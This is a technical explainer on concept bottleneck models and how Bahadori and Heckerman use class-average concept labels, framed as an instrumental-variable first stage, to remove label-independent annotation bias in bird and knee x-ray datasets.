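# Debiasing concept bottleneck models for interpretable prediction

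## How a concept bottleneck model predicts a label through concepts

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that predicts a label in two steps. It first predicts concepts from an input such as a photograph of a bird. Concepts are attributes that a person can understand and check, such as "has a black wing". The model then predicts the label, such as the bird's species, using only those predicted concepts. An ordinary image classifier goes straight from pixels to label, with no readable step in between. With a CBM, the user can read the concepts behind a prediction, and can also correct one by hand and recompute the label, which researchers call an intervention.

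In 2009, systems for recognising faces and identifying animals already predicted attributes first and then used them to predict the label, but end-to-end networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, returned to the idea with a method that applies to any end-to-end network. The method resizes one of the network's layers so that it has one unit per concept, and adds a loss that pushes each unit towards its concept.

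A CBM's explanation is only as good as its concepts. The model can name the right species and still report a green back on a bird whose back is not green, perhaps because reflections tinted the photograph, or because annotators made that mistake often enough in the training photographs for the network to learn it. In *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, Bahadori and Heckerman (2020) proposed using the labels to remove such errors from the concepts.

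### From photograph to species

Write $x$ for the input, $c$ for the vector of its $k$ annotated concepts and $y$ for the label. The concept predictor $g$ maps the input to $k$ predicted concepts, $\hat{c} = g(x)$. The label predictor $f$ maps those to a label. The whole model is

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)),$$

and the bottleneck is the restriction that $x$ can influence $\hat{y}$ only through $\hat{c}$.

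In the bird model that Koh and colleagues built, $g$ is Inception-v3, an image network pretrained on a large photo collection. It takes a 299-by-299-pixel photograph and outputs 112 logits, one for each concept. A logit is a score that can be any real number, and the logistic function $\sigma(\ell) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ converts it to a probability. For a photograph of a Pelagic Cormorant, a dark seabird, a logit of 3 for "black back" means a probability of 0.95, and a logit of −2 for "green back" means 0.12. The label predictor $f$ is a single linear layer with one weight per concept for each of 200 species. For each species, it multiplies the logits by the corresponding weights and adds the products. It then predicts the species with the highest total.

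An explanation can be wrong even when the label is right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the bottleneck had only three concepts, with logits of 3 for "black back", −2 for "green back" and 1 for "bill about as long as the head". If the weights for Pelagic Cormorant are 1.0, −0.3 and 0.8, its total is 4.4. If the weights for Green Violetear, a hummingbird, are −1.0, 1.5 and −0.2, its total is −6.2. If reflections on the water then raise the "green back" logit from −2 to 3, the cormorant's total falls to 2.9 and the hummingbird's rises to 1.3. The model still predicts "Pelagic Cormorant", but it now assigns 95% probability to a green back that the bird does not have. Label accuracy does not capture this mistake, so Koh and colleagues measure concept accuracy separately.

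The model predicts the concepts first and then the label, but in the world the label may well cause the concepts. Koh and colleagues note that swelling does not cause arthritis, yet a model can use it to predict arthritis because the two occur together. Similarly, a cormorant has dark feathers because of its species. Bahadori and Heckerman rely on this causal direction, from label to concept, when they use the label to clean the concepts.

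### Three ways to train the two parts

Training needs triples $(x_i, c_i, y_i)$ of an input, its concept annotations and its label. Let $L_Y$ measure the error on the label and $L_{C_j}$ the error on concept $j$. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of fitting $f$ and $g$.

**Independent training** fits the two parts separately:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c_i), y_i\big), \qquad \hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i), c_{i,j}\big).$$

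The label predictor $f$ learns from annotated concepts, but at test time it receives concepts predicted by $g$. Its training therefore doesn't account for $g$'s errors. If $g$ predicts tail colour poorly, $f$ still gives tail colour as much weight as if it were perfectly annotated.

**Sequential training** fits $\hat{g}$ in the same way, holds it fixed, and then fits the label predictor to its output:

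$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x_i)), y_i\big).$$

Now $f$ can adapt to how well $g$ predicts each concept, for instance by relying less on tail colour. The concept predictions do not change, because the label loss does not update $g$.

**Joint training** fits both parts at once:

$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i), c_{i,j}\big) \Big].$$

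Joint training can also change the predicted concepts when doing so makes the label easier to predict. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of concept errors relative to label errors. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, concept errors stop affecting training and the model becomes a standard network. As it grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training. Because joint training can adjust the concepts to help predict the label, a concept score can come to carry information about the label that the true concept does not contain, a problem called leakage.

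The best $\lambda$ depends on the data. Koh and colleagues chose the value that gave the highest label accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 0.01 for birds and 1 for knee x-rays. With $\lambda$ at 0.01 on the x-rays, the predicted concepts matched their intended meanings so poorly that replacing them with the correct values made the label predictions slightly worse.

### The bird photographs and the knee x-rays

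Most of the evidence about CBMs comes from one collection of bird pictures, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB). In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues describe 11,788 photographs of 200 species, which they collected from Flickr. Most species have 60 pictures. The birds fly, swim or perch half hidden behind branches, and the lighting and background vary. They took the vocabulary for the concepts from an online tool for identifying birds. It has 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options.

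Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk filled in the values. Five workers marked the position of each body part in every photograph, but only one worker per photograph judged the attributes. That worker recorded whether each attribute was present and rated their certainty as 1 (not visible), 2 (guessing), 3 (probably) or 4 (definitely). The workers were not birding experts, and some of the options are hard to tell apart. Koh and colleagues mention birds whose belly one worker called red and another called rufous, a reddish brown.

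To remove this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow pictures have the annotation "black wing", every crow picture gets it, even one where the wings are out of the frame. They then kept only the attributes that were present in at least 10 species after the vote, which left 112 of the 312. These are called class-level annotations, because all photographs of a species share one list of 112 zeros and ones. The original worker judgements are image-level annotations, with separate values for each photograph.

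The majority vote removes some real differences between birds as well as workers' mistakes. Koh and colleagues assume that all members of a species look alike, but concede that this fails when body parts are hidden or when birds differ in sex or age. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the vote removes an attribute that a worker correctly saw if only a minority of the species' pictures show it. If the males of a species were red and the females brown, and males appeared in 40% of the pictures, no bird of that species would be labeled red after the vote.

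This preprocessing has nevertheless become the convention. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses the same 112 attributes, with 4,794 photographs for training, 1,200 for validation and 5,794 for testing. Bahadori and Heckerman instead kept all 312 attributes and used the image-level judgements, including their certainty scores.

The other dataset in the 2020 experiments consists of knee x-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of patients who have osteoarthritis of the knee or are at risk of it. It has 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, each of one knee at one point in time. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity. The concepts are ten clinical signs, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space in different parts of the knee. Radiologists annotated the concepts for each image, so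 two knees with the same grade can have different annotations. Two radiologists read each grade, with a procedure for settling certain disagreements, but only one judged most of the concepts.

The x-ray data had gaps even though experts annotated it. Except for joint space narrowing, the study assessed the concepts only in participants who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and filled in zeros, so the patient's grades determined some of the concept values. The zeros also made most grade 0 knees indistinguishable from grade 1 knees by their concepts, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades and used a scale from 0 to 3.

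### What the bottleneck cost in accuracy

Koh and colleagues compared the three training schemes with a standard network that had the same kind of architecture but no concept loss. They measured label error as the share of test photographs given the wrong species for birds, and as the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the predicted grade for knees.

| Model | Bird label error | Bird concept error | Knee grade RMSE | Knee concept RMSE |
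|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.240 | 0.034 | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 0.243 | 0.034 | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 0.199 | 0.031 | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Standard network | 0.175 | 0.093 (probe) | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) |

On bird classification, the bottleneck raised error by between six and seven percentage points under independent and sequential training, and by 2.4 points under joint training. Sequential training lets the label predictor adapt to the concept predictor's mistakes, but this had no measurable benefit over independent training. The gain came from letting the concept predictions change to suit the label task during joint training. Part of that gain also depended on passing raw logits to the label predictor. When Koh and colleagues passed probabilities instead, the joint model's error rose from 0.199 to 0.224.

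For the entries marked "probe", Koh and colleagues fitted a linear model to predict the concepts from the internal activations of the trained standard network. On birds, this gave about three times as many concept errors as a CBM. The CBM's 3% concept error needs some caution, however, because the target values came from the majority vote, so a network that recognises the species can score well on all 112 concepts without finding the wing in the picture.

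Some of the lost accuracy may come from an incomplete concept list. A list is complete if the input holds no further information about the label once the concepts are known. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) gives the example of a list without "scales", which makes it hard for a model to recognise reptiles. When he trained CBMs on CUB with varying numbers of concepts, short lists hurt independently trained models more than models that allow some leakage. This is consistent with the advantage of joint training in the 2020 results.

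On knees, the bottleneck cost nothing. Sequential and joint models did slightly better than the standard network, and a sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match it. To see when this might happen, Koh and colleagues analysed a simple case in which every relation is linear and the concepts capture what matters. Let $d$ be the number of input dimensions, $k$ the number of concepts, and $r$ the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by the variance of the noise in the label. What they proved for large samples then comes to

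$$\frac{\text{excess error of the independent CBM}}{\text{excess error of the standard model}} \;\le\; \frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}.$$

With one concept for every hundred input dimensions and noiseless concepts, the bound is 0.01, a large advantage for the CBM. It rises to about 0.5 if the concepts are as noisy as the label, and to 0.91 if their noise variance is ten times the label's, which leaves almost no guaranteed advantage. These numbers do not carry over to real images, which are not linear problems. But the formula shows that noise in the concepts can cancel the statistical benefit of a bottleneck, which is a reason to clean them even when explanations are not the goal.

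### Concepts without annotators

Few datasets come with 312 attributes per picture, and collecting them is expensive, so since about 2023 many researchers have obtained concepts from language models and vision-language models. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each bird species, and filtered the answers. They then used CLIP, a vision-language model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, to supply the training signal for each concept. Their CBM reached 74.31% accuracy on CUB without human concept annotations, compared with 76.70% for a standard network. Other methods use an object detector that takes text descriptions and marks where each concept appears in the image.

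Vision-language models that replace human annotators also make errors. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) gave these models the same concept vocabulary that human annotators had used. The machine annotations could differ considerably from the human ones, depending on the task, and good label accuracy did not indicate good concepts. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, where linear CBMs scored above 85% on a set of 100 image classes even though the "concepts" were random strings of letters. If the concept predictor and the label predictor are both linear maps on top of an image network, their product is also a linear map, so the model can classify images whatever the concepts are called. To prevent this, Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear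 layer into the concept predictor.

### Two kinds of bias

The training data can contain spurious correlations no matter who supplies the annotations. These correlations hold for most of the training examples but not in general, so a model that relies on them fails on examples where they don't hold. A common source is a confounder, an unobserved cause that affects two variables and so makes them correlate although neither influences the other. Bahadori and Heckerman write $u$ for a confounder that affects both the image and its concept annotations, $x \leftarrow u \rightarrow c$. Random annotation errors are a simpler problem because they make $c$ noisy but don't correspond to anything in the image.

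The Pelagic Cormorant from the earlier example is a real case of confounding in CUB. In one photograph, the colour of the image and the reflections misled the annotator, who gave "green back" and "green upper tail" the maximum score of 1.0. Those scores average 0.12 and 0.07 over all pictures of the species. The conditions of the photograph are the confounder, since they changed both the pixels and the annotation. If this happens often enough in the training data, the concept predictor learns to predict green body parts from a greenish picture. This bias is label-independent because it comes from context unrelated to the label, as such a tint can appear in a photograph of any species.

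Label-correlated bias comes from context that tends to appear with the label, such as the water in most photographs of ducks. To measure the effect, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of CUB photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, mostly water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A standard network averaged 97.3% accuracy on the test pictures, but only 60.0% on the combination of bird type and background where it did worst.

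The same shortcut can still occur in a bottleneck model. For example, the concept predictor might raise its score for "duck-like shape" whenever there is water in the picture. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, warn that such shortcuts can be hidden among the other concepts in standard CBMs, so a user has no separate "water" concept to remove. Koh and colleagues found CBMs more robust than a standard network on TravelingBirds, a dataset in which they changed the backgrounds between training and testing, but they did not expect this benefit from an arbitrary set of concepts.

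The two biases behave very differently when we use labels to clean concepts. Averaging the annotations over many photographs of one species reduces the effect of an occasional green reflection to a small constant that is the same for every species. The effect of the water behind the ducks remains, because water appears in nearly all of the duck pictures and few of the others. Bahadori and Heckerman assume that $u$ is independent of $y$, which restricts their method to label-independent bias.

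## How context and annotation errors bias the concepts

Bahadori and Heckerman looked for label-independent bias in CUB by predicting every concept twice, once from the photograph and once from the species. The photograph was the better predictor for 112 of the 312 concepts. If all birds of a species shared the same attributes and the annotators recorded them correctly, the photograph could not do better, because the species would be enough to predict every annotation.

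### Predicting each concept twice

Bahadori and Heckerman first converted each worker's judgement into one of seven evenly spaced scores, from 0 for an attribute that is "definitely" absent to 1 for one that is "definitely" present. A guess that the attribute is present scores 4/6. A judgement of "not visible" scores 0.5, whether or not the worker marked the attribute as present.

To predict the scores from the photographs, they used ResNet152, a pretrained image network. To predict them from the species, they used the species' average score. If crows average 0.9 on "black wing", the prediction for every crow is 0.9. They compared both sets of predictions with the annotations of the test photographs using the Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if photographs with higher predicted scores always have higher annotated scores, and 0 if the rankings have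 no relation.

The photograph gave the higher correlation for 112 concepts. (Koh and colleagues also kept 112 attributes, but this is a coincidence.) Bahadori and Heckerman refer to the ten concepts with the largest gaps but list only nine: green, rufous, pink, purple and iridescent backs, and orange, pink, purple and iridescent upper tails. They say that an image's context can easily confound such colours.

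### Why the photograph can do better than the species

A prediction based on species is the same for every crow, so it cannot reflect differences between crow pictures. A prediction based on the photograph matches the annotations better when they vary within a species and something in the picture varies with them. Confounding creates this pattern, as when reflections misled the cormorant's annotator.

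Bahadori and Heckerman name noise as another possible cause, but noise makes the photograph a better predictor than the species average only if it is visible in the photograph, as chance differences between individual birds are. An annotator's accidental slip isn't visible there, so the network can't predict it any better than the species average can.

Such differences are often real. For the imagined species with red males in 40% of its pictures and brown females in the rest, the average for "red breast" is 0.4, while a good image network predicts nearly 1 for the males and nearly 0 for the females. The photograph therefore predicts the concept much better than the species does, even though nothing misled the annotator. So the count of 112 doesn't measure how many concepts are biased. Real variation may explain the gap for some of the 112, and confounding can also affect concepts that the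 species still predicts better.

The colours with the largest gaps suggest that visibility matters too. Few birds have a pink back, so nearly all scores for "pink back" should lie between 0 and 0.5, and the differences between them mostly reflect how sure the worker was that there was no pink. An image network can learn to recognise when the back is out of view, which the species average cannot reflect. This would explain why backs and upper tails dominate the list, since a bird facing the camera hides both. The bird's position is then a confounder, because it affects both the picture and the annotation.

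Sampling error may add to the gap. After setting aside some pictures for validation, Bahadori and Heckerman had about 25 training photographs per species. If 5% of a species' pictures are wrongly annotated "pink back", the standard error of an average over 25 pictures is about 4 percentage points, nearly as large as the average. The image network should be less affected by this error because it learns from all 200 species at once.

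Twelve photographs that Bahadori and Heckerman print as examples give more direct evidence of confounding. One shows the Pelagic Cormorant with the falsely green back. In seven others, which show Fish Crows, Ivory Gulls and Northern Waterthrushes, the listed colour concepts all score 0.5. The Ivory Gull is white, and its "green back" score averages 0.06 over the species. Bahadori and Heckerman chose photographs whose annotations differed strongly from the debiased values, so the examples show that context disturbs annotators but can't show how often. In their abstract, they claim only evidence for the "potential existence" of spurious associations.

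### The causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. Bahadori and Heckerman start from an ideal chain:

$$y \rightarrow c \rightarrow x$$

A bird's species determines its attributes, apart from some chance variation, and the attributes determine the picture. A CBM predicts in the opposite direction, from picture to attributes to species. This works because a statistical link is equally strong in both directions. For example, if cormorants tend to have black backs, a black back is also evidence for a cormorant.

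The ideal chain makes no distinction between a bird's attributes and what the annotator wrote down. The more realistic graph separates them. It has a variable $d$ for the concepts free of confounding, and keeps $c$ for the annotations:

$$y \to d, \qquad d \to c, \qquad d \to x, \qquad u \to c, \qquad u \to x, \qquad y \to x$$

The confounder $u$ covers circumstances such as the light or a branch in front of the bird. The direct arrow from $y$ to $x$ allows for an incomplete concept list. In *Improving explainable AI's explanations*, Amazon Science's plain-language account of the method, Bahadori gives the example of experts who label birds by image features missing from the list.

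### The three equations

Bahadori and Heckerman write the graph as three equations:

$$d = f_1(y) + \varepsilon_d$$

$$c = d + h(u)$$

$$x = f_2(u, d) + f_3(y) + \varepsilon_x$$

Both $d$ and $c$ are vectors with one entry per concept. The functions $f_1$, $f_2$, $f_3$ and $h$ can take any form, including non-linear. The cormorant photograph illustrates what each term means.

| Term | Meaning | In the cormorant photograph |
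|---|---|---|
| $f_1(y)$ | Concept values typical of the label | A "green back" value near 0 |
| $\varepsilon_d$ | How this individual differs from the typical one | Any real green sheen beyond what is usual for the species |
| $h(u)$ | What the circumstances add to the annotation | The increase in the "green back" score due to the reflections |
| $f_2(u,d)$ | What the circumstances and the concepts together contribute to the image | Black feathers that look greenish in this light |
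| $f_3(y)$ | What the label contributes to the image outside the listed concepts | Typical features of the species that none of the 312 attributes describes |
| $\varepsilon_x$ | Remaining variation in the image | Camera noise |

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$c = f_1(y) + \varepsilon_d + h(u).$$

The cormorant's "green back" score is 0.88 above its species average. If that average is close to the typical value $f_1(y)$, the 0.88 is the sum of $\varepsilon_d$ and $h(u)$. The annotations and labels alone cannot show how much comes from each, since a cormorant with a truly green back and one in green light could have the same score. Bahadori and Heckerman accept this ambiguity and attribute the whole difference to the confounder and noise. The colour of the red males in the earlier example is part of $d$, through $\varepsilon_d$, but their method averages it away together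 with the confounding.

An annotator's accidental error has no separate term. It cannot be part of $\varepsilon_d$, because a change in $d$ would also change the image. It can only be a component of $u$ that affects the annotation but not the image.

### What the equations assume

The method depends most on the assumption that $u$ is independent of $y$, meaning that knowing the species does not help to guess the circumstances of the photograph. This is plausible for greenish light but less so for a hidden belly, since swimming birds hide their bellies more often than perching birds do. CUB does not record $u$, so nobody can fully check the assumption from the data.

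Bahadori and Heckerman assume this independence only when the picture $x$ and the annotation $c$ are unobserved, because seeing either one can break it. For example, once a picture shows a green-looking bird, learning that it is a cormorant makes green light more likely.

Bahadori's example of a confounder in the Amazon Science article does not fit the assumption well. He describes birds with spatulate (spoon-shaped) bills that photographers consistently capture on the water. But a spatulate bill is a trait of particular species, so the water also correlates with the species, as it does with ducks, and is therefore a label-correlated bias.

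The second equation also assumes that the circumstances shift the annotation by the same amount whatever the bird looks like. Green light would have to raise the "green back" score equally for a black bird and a green one, which is impossible if the green bird already has the maximum score of 1. The "not visible" option violates this assumption more clearly because it moves every score to 0.5. No single $h(u)$ can both lower the "green back" score from 1 to 0.5 for a hidden green back and raise it from 0 to 0.5 for a hidden black one.

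The third assumption is that causation runs from the label to the concepts to the image. Bahadori and Heckerman need this direction to keep $u$ independent of $y$. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) has a different graph, in which the concepts and some irrelevant factors produce the image, and the image determines the label. Anything that alters the image, including the light, could then alter the label. For birds, the direction from label to image is reasonable, because a bird's species is fixed before anyone photographs it. It is harder to justify for knee grades, because radiologists read the grade from the x-ray, so a poor image could affect both the grade and the annotated signs.

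### Models with a causal graph among the concepts

Bahadori and Heckerman's graph has no arrows between concepts. In this graph, a black wing and a black back occur together because the same species has both. Bahadori and Heckerman contrast this with earlier work by Goyal and colleagues, who modelled spurious correlations among the concepts themselves, and write that the better choice depends on the problem. Several newer CBMs put a causal graph inside the bottleneck.

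A standard CBM treats every concept as a direct cause of the label. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that this can mislead. If such a model explains a lung cancer diagnosis by "smoker" and "cough", a reader might conclude that coughing less lowers the risk of cancer. Their model instead computes the variables in causal order. Each variable $V_i$, whether concept or label, is a weighted sum of its direct causes, which the formula calls its parents $\mathrm{PA}_i$:

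$$V_i = \sum_{V_j \in \mathrm{PA}_i} \theta_{ij}(x)\, V_j$$

A neural network computes the weights $\theta_{ij}(x)$ from the input, so they can differ between patients. The model predicts variables without parents directly from the input. On a small medical dataset, it predicts bronchitis partly from smoking, and then shortness of breath partly from bronchitis.

Experts can supply the graph, or an automated procedure can learn it. De Felice and colleagues first use a search algorithm to propose links that fit the annotations. The data often don't determine which way a link points, so a language model with access to retrieved documents then selects a direction or deletes the link. On a network of protein signals with 17 true links, the search alone made 17 mistakes, and adding the language model reduced that to 7.

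De Felice and colleagues tested whether this helps against spurious correlations, using coloured pictures of handwritten digits labelled as odd or even. All odd digits were green in training, and all even digits were green in testing. The search algorithm linked colour to parity, and the language model correctly deleted the link. The model still failed on the test pictures, as did all the others, because the network that processes the pictures had learned the colours. It outperformed the others only when the researchers corrected the digit by hand, which raised its accuracy to about 90%, the largest improvement of any model.

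The experiment shows that such a graph can represent and remove a false relation between two recorded concepts, such as colour and parity. However, it cannot represent an unrecorded cause that affects both the image and the annotation. The search algorithm assumes that the recorded variables include the relevant causes, and De Felice and colleagues leave hidden confounders to future work.

Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, assume outright that there are no unobserved confounders among the concepts and the label. They also take the graph as given and the concept list as complete. Their aim is to let one correction by hand update the other concepts. After a correction, they combine two distributions over the concept values $a$. One comes from the neural network, which sees the image, and the other from the causal graph, which does not:

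$$\tilde{p}(a \mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{network}}(a \mid x)^{1-\alpha}\; p_{\text{graph}}(a)^{\alpha}$$

One of Chen and Zhao's tests uses pairs of coloured digits, with the sum as the label. The second digit is one more than the first in 80% of cases. Suppose a user corrects the first digit to 3. Because of the colours, the network wrongly gives the second digit a 90% probability of being 7 and a 5% probability of being 4. The graph gives 80% to 4 and about 2% to 7. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, the value they used for such shifts, the combined distribution makes 4 about 19 times as likely as 7.

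Chen and Zhao reversed the pairing of colours and digits between training and testing. Before any correction, concept accuracy fell from over 92% to below 40% for every model they compared, including their own graph-based model. Their model recovered best once they began to correct digits.

These models also assume a different direction of causation than Bahadori and Heckerman do. Chen and Zhao require that the label never causes a concept. De Felice and colleagues keep only concepts upstream of the label. If the species causes every attribute, no attribute is upstream of it, and their model would have no concepts from which to predict the species. When they used CUB, they changed the task to predicting a "survival" label, which they derived by logical rules from attributes such as bill shape and tail pattern, so that the concepts caused the label.

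Some work uses "causal" only for effects inside the model. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) point out that a bird classifier might report "has red plumage" for every cardinal while its prediction depends on the crest. They train the model so that absent concepts have no effect on its output and the concepts present account for all of it. This addresses the mismatch between explanation and prediction but does not protect against wrong annotations, because the training uses the annotations to determine which concepts are present.

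For bird attributes, a common cause is often a more natural explanation than a chain of causes. A black crown usually comes with a black throat, for example, but does not cause it. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) represents such patterns with hidden classes, each of which stands for a typical combination of concepts. The concepts are independent given the hidden class, and correcting one concept changes the others by making some hidden classes more probable. On CUB, this raised label accuracy to 72.4%, from 67.5% for a standard CBM. But a hidden class could also capture a tint that led annotators to mark several body parts green at once, and the model cannot distinguish this from a green bird. In Bahadori and Heckerman's graph, the common cause is instead the label, which is recorded for every photograph in the training data.

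## First stage: estimating the concepts from the label

Every training photograph comes with a label, so Bahadori and Heckerman can predict its concepts from the label alone and use the predictions in place of the annotations. For birds, each photograph gets the average scores of its species. A Pelagic Cormorant wrongly scored 1.0 for "green back" gets 0.12, like every other Pelagic Cormorant. This is the first of the method's three stages, and it borrows from instrumental variables, a technique economists developed to estimate causal effects despite confounders they cannot observe.

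### Instrumental variables and two-stage least squares

Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, explains the technique with smoking and lung cancer. Suppose an unknown gene makes people more prone to nicotine addiction and also directly raises their risk of lung cancer. Heavy smokers then get more cancer partly because of the gene, so a simple comparison with light smokers exaggerates the harm of smoking. Researchers cannot compare people with the same gene, because nobody has recorded it, and they cannot ethically make people smoke. But they can use the tobacco tax, which differs between American states. A high tax makes people smoke less and is unrelated to their genes.

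Some invented numbers show how this helps. Let $z$ be 1 in high-tax states and 0 in low-tax states, and let $u$ be 1 for people with the gene and 0 for everyone else. Half the people live in each kind of state, and half of the people in each have the gene. The number of packs smoked per day, $a$, and the cancer risk on some scale, $r$, are

$$a = 2 + u - z, \qquad r = 2a + 3u.$$

One more pack a day therefore adds 2 to the risk.

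| State | Gene | Packs a day | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low tax | No | 2 | 4 |
| Low tax | Yes | 3 | 9 |
| High tax | No | 1 | 2 |
| High tax | Yes | 2 | 7 |

Ordinary least squares fits the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. For these four groups, the line's slope is 3.5 per pack instead of 2, because people who smoke more are also more likely to have the gene.

Two-stage least squares gives the right answer. The first stage predicts smoking from the tax alone, which yields 2.5 packs in low-tax states and 1.5 in high-tax states. The second stage fits a line to the risk using these predictions instead of the actual number of packs. The average risk is 6.5 in low-tax states and 4.5 in high-tax states, so the estimated effect is 2 per pack. The gene is equally common in both kinds of state, so it adds 1.5 to both averages and does not affect the difference between them.

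A variable such as the tax is called an instrument. Dean, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *Towards causal effect estimation with learned instrument representations*, list three conditions that it must meet:

- Relevance: the instrument must be related to the cause under study. A tax that smokers ignore is useless.
- Exclusion: it must affect the outcome only through that cause. The tax would fail if states spent the revenue on treatments that prevent lung cancer.
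- Unconfoundedness: it must be independent of the unobserved confounder. The tax would fail if people with the gene tended to move to low-tax states.

In the smoking example, the first stage computes the average for each group. This is true whenever the instrument sorts people into groups and the first stage has a separate value for each. With two groups, the final estimate is the Wald estimator, which is one difference in averages divided by another. *Cholera IV Study* applies it to households supplied by one of two water companies, Lambeth or Vauxhall. It divides the difference in cholera between the two companies' customers by the difference in how many of them received impure water.

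Angrist and Pischke's *Instrumental Variables in Action* gives an example with more groups. American children born early in the year start school older, so they have completed less schooling when they can legally drop out. This makes quarter of birth an instrument for estimating the effect of schooling on wages. The first stage replaces each man's schooling with the average for men born in the same year and quarter. The estimated wage gain per year of school was about 7.5% with ordinary regression and ranged from about 6% to 11% with the two-stage method, depending on the instruments and control variables.

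### Deriving the class average

In Bahadori and Heckerman's method, the label is the instrument. It corresponds to the tax, the annotated concept to smoking, and the image to lung cancer. The confounder is something like green light, which changes both the annotation and the image.

Unlike the economists, they want clean concept values for training a model that will later predict concepts from images, rather than a measure of how strongly a concept affects the image. They therefore keep the first stage and reverse the direction of the second.

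The derivation starts from the equation for an annotation, $c = f_1(y) + \varepsilon_d + h(u)$, which adds up the value typical of the label, the individual's real difference from it and the effect of the confounder. Averaging over all examples with the same label gives

$$E[c \mid y] = f_1(y) + E[\varepsilon_d \mid y] + E[h(u) \mid y].$$

The first term does not change, because $f_1(y)$ is the same for every example with that label. The next step needs the assumption that $u$ is independent of $y$. If green light is equally common for all species, its average effect is also the same for all species, so $E[h(u) \mid y] = E[h(u)]$. The individual differences $\varepsilon_d$ are independent of the label too, by assumption, and the same step applies to them. The result is

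$$E[c \mid y] = f_1(y) + k, \qquad k = E[\varepsilon_d] + E[h(u)].$$

The constant $k$ has one entry per concept and does not depend on the label. Subtracting the mean over the whole dataset removes it:

$$E[c \mid y] - E[c] = f_1(y) - E[f_1(y)].$$

This recovers the differences between classes but not their absolute level. Pelagic Cormorants average 0.12 on "green back", but if green light adds 0.05 to every species' average, their typical value is 0.07. We cannot detect this constant from the annotations and labels. Bahadori and Heckerman subtract the mean only when they compute explanations, so the values they train on still contain the constant. They point out that these values stay within the range of the original annotations, which keeps them readable.

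For labels in general, they estimate $E[c \mid y]$ with a neural network that predicts the concepts from the label. This is necessary when the label is continuous, because few examples then share exactly the same value. In their synthetic data, each label is a list of 100 real numbers. When the labels are categories, such as bird species, no network is needed, because the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the concepts in each class.

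The majority vote that Koh and colleagues applied to CUB is a cruder form of the same calculation. If $c_j$ is 1 when a worker marked attribute $j$ as present and 0 otherwise, the vote gives every picture of species $y$ the value

$$c_j^{\text{vote}}(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } E[c_j \mid y] > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Besides noise, the vote reduces label-independent bias. Suppose green light causes workers to mark "green back" in an extra 10% of the pictures of every species. A species at 20% rises to 30%, and its value after the vote is still 0, so the bias disappears. But a species at 45% rises to 55%, and the vote gives a green back to all its pictures, while the plain average would be off by only 0.1. The vote also gives the same value to an attribute marked in 55% of pictures as to one marked in 95%.

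The first stage changes nothing on datasets where all images of a class have the same concept values. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses one such dataset, Animals with Attributes 2, which has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal. Its 85 attributes describe each kind of animal as a whole, so averaging them over the images of a class returns the values each image already had.

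### An example with two classes

Let the label $y$ be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let a single concept have the true value $d = 0.1 + 0.6y$. The confounder $u$ is also 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the annotation is $c = d + 0.2u$.

| Label $y$ | Confounder $u$ | True concept $d$ | Annotation $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

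If $u$ is independent of $y$, all four rows are equally common. The class averages are then 0.2 and 0.8, both too high by the constant $k = 0.1$. Subtracting their overall mean of 0.5 gives −0.3 and +0.3. The true values, 0.1 and 0.7, have a mean of 0.4, and subtracting it also gives −0.3 and +0.3, so the first stage has removed the confounder's effect.

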